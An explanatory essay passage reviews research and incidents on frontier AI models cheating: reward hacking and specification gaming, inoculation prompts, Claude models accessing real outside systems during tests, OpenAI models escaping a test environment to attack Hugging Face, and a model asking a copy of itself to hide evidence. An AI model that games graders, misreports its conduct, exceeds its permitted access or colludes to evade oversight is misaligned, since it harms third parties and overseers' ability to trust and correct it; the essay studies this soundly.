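The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government, has also tested models for cheating. Five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden pieces of text in simulated computer systems, under clear rules about what they could do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to cheat at least sometimes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent.

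AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, and often had not reasoned about it beforehand. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

The denials don't prove dishonesty, because a model that had misread the rules would also deny breaking them. An admission is ambiguous too, since a model may recognise cheating when someone points to it without having represented it as cheating at the time. Similarly, a driver may realise he has been speeding only after a passenger complains.

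A model's chain of thought reveals some kinds of act more reliably than others. METR (2025) gave models clues to the answers of problems. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always showed that it was using the clue. An elaborate exploit would therefore probably show up in the chain of thought, but a simple shortcut might not. This makes the absence of reasoning about the rule in AISI's tests hard to interpret, since a quick violation may involve none.

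### What training strengthens

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause of such behaviour in training. They built eight situations, most of them unrelated to code. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. The scoring program, which the model can read, checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and made up a summary of the missing article. It would be strange to misread the task as asking for this, because a person who wants an article summarised has no use for an invented summary.

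In another situation, a customer service model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers compared how often it left out the link for angry and for friendly customers. If it left out the link for 10 per cent of friendly customers and 30 per cent of angry ones, its score for gaming would be 20 per cent. Subtracting the rate for friendly customers keeps ordinary mistakes from counting as gaming.

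Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made one model from the other with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model gamed its instructions more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301 per cent in the coding situations and 43 per cent in the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a similar comparison on a different test, where the rate rose from 0.6 per cent in DeepSeek-V3 to 13.9 per cent in a version trained with reinforcement learning.

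Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the complicated situations to cheat. But training may also have rewarded similar behavior. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of tailoring code to particular tests partly to rewards for doing so in training. A model with such a habit may exploit a test without considering the user's wishes.

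More time to think doesn't reliably make models less likely to game their instructions. All six models that the researchers tested at both low and high reasoning effort did so more often at high effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. One might expect reflection to reduce the behaviour if it were only a reflex.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to separating a model's beliefs from its choices. As Rogero describes it, the researchers trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then checked which it followed when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Yudkowsky's argument implies this result for a system whose rewards come from the grader. Hibbard could reply that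 he wanted the reinforcement to come from people's agreement.

A model can know how to satisfy a grader without exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately scores whether a model checks its work against the intended task, whether it predicts what the grader will accept, and whether it finds a way to exploit the gap between the two. In the environment studied, only models that showed a measurable understanding of the grader visibly hacked the reward. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen that understanding, while safety behaviour partly kept it from leading to reward hacking.

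### Giving a model permission to hack

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking could also change a model's behaviour in other areas. It studied the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its commercial models. According to Rogero, models that learned to hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

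Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes examples of how researchers word such permission. In one prompt, they ask the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps the developers find weaknesses in their tests. In another, they tell it that the only goal is to pass the grading script and that the task description is just a guide.

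The permission changes what the developers want, so hacking no longer goes against their wishes. The model can earn the reward with the same lines of code either way, but the reward may strengthen a disposition to do as people ask if hacking is permitted, and a disposition to act against their wishes if it isn't.

If that is why the method works, the model must be sensitive to the permission, and it probably represents something about whether the conduct is welcome. A system with no representation of anyone's wishes would learn the same lesson with or without permission. But Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it.

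Changing what a model has read about reward hacking seems to be less effective than giving it permission to do it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on artificial documents about reward hacking and found that this did not protect them from the wider misbehaviour. It also asked the models what they thought of reward hacking and had another model score the answers from 0 (strong disapproval) to 100 (strong approval). A developer who relied on such answers could easily misjudge what the model had learned to do.

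### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. At first this looked like plain misreading. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic therefore concluded that the models had mostly mistaken real systems for parts of a simulated exercise.

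After a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

The investigators returned to selected points in the records, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue from there many times. This is a good way to tell misreading from indifference because it changes what the model has reason to believe without changing its task. They examined three models in depth, and each responded differently.

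| Model | What it usually said about the target | Effect of changing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | a notice that access was not permitted reduced contact with the target from about 69% to 23% of replays, and a direct order to 0% |
| an internal research model | simulated | it backed off in 5.5% of replays, but in 100% when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real |
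| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated | strong hints that the target was real changed what it said but not what it did, while an unambiguous statement stopped its original plan |

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that its target was real rather than simulated. When investigators asked, it said in 89 per cent of cases that the company was real and in 75 per cent that it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission did. This fits a misreading about permission, though a careless one, since the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays and always conceded, when asked who had granted it, that nobody had.

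The research model did make the mistake that Anthropic first described, and its belief had a large effect on its actions. It had also tried to find out the truth. But when investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 66 per cent of it to come from a real system, compared with 31 per cent during the model's original deliberation.

The same comparison showed a much larger gap for Mythos 5. Separate copies took 79 per cent of the evidence as real, while the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent during the incident. At one decision point, stronger hints raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45 per cent.

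Mythos 5 doesn't fit system M, because if a misreading had driven its actions, they should have weakened when the evidence changed that reading. It doesn't quite fit system I either, because system I has no need to convince itself that its victims are imaginary and would not have stopped when someone stated plainly that they were real.

Anthropic's explanation is that the drive to finish the task influenced how the model read the evidence. If so, the false belief came partly from what the model was already doing, and correcting it once might not be enough. After the unambiguous statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry out its plan in 22 per cent of replays. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

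The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible real harm in 27 per cent of answers when investigators described the question as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. This suggests that what the model wrote may not fully explain its actions, but Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence because the translations can contain invented content.

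Loosemore had argued that a machine which explained away such evidence would make similar mistakes everywhere and so never become dangerous. Mythos 5 explained evidence away for hours and was still competent enough to harm real organisations. It was nowhere near overpowering humanity, so this doesn't refute his claim about superintelligence. But it shows that a system can reason with bias about one question and still be quite skilled. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe.

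Misconfiguration can't explain every incident. AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Those models had to get past a barrier first, so it is less plausible that they thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

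### Whether newer models do better

Some results have improved. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, compares how often two of the company's models hacked tasks they could not complete honestly.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| coding, with a warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| using a computer, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
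| using a computer, with a warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in every row, and the warnings worked better on it. In the computer tasks, the warning cut its hacking rate by more than two-thirds, while Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the warning than without it.

Anthropic also simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had caused harm. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't show how often they would do the same to a real target.

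Anthropic found that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, and thinks this training may explain some of the improvement. If so, greater intelligence alone does not account for it. Comparisons between models support the same conclusion, because capability has no consistent effect on cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, in which more capable models hacked less overall.

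A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at hiding bad behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it. This concern was based on incidents OpenAI had shared, in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that tests before release can't rule out better hiding, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check for it.
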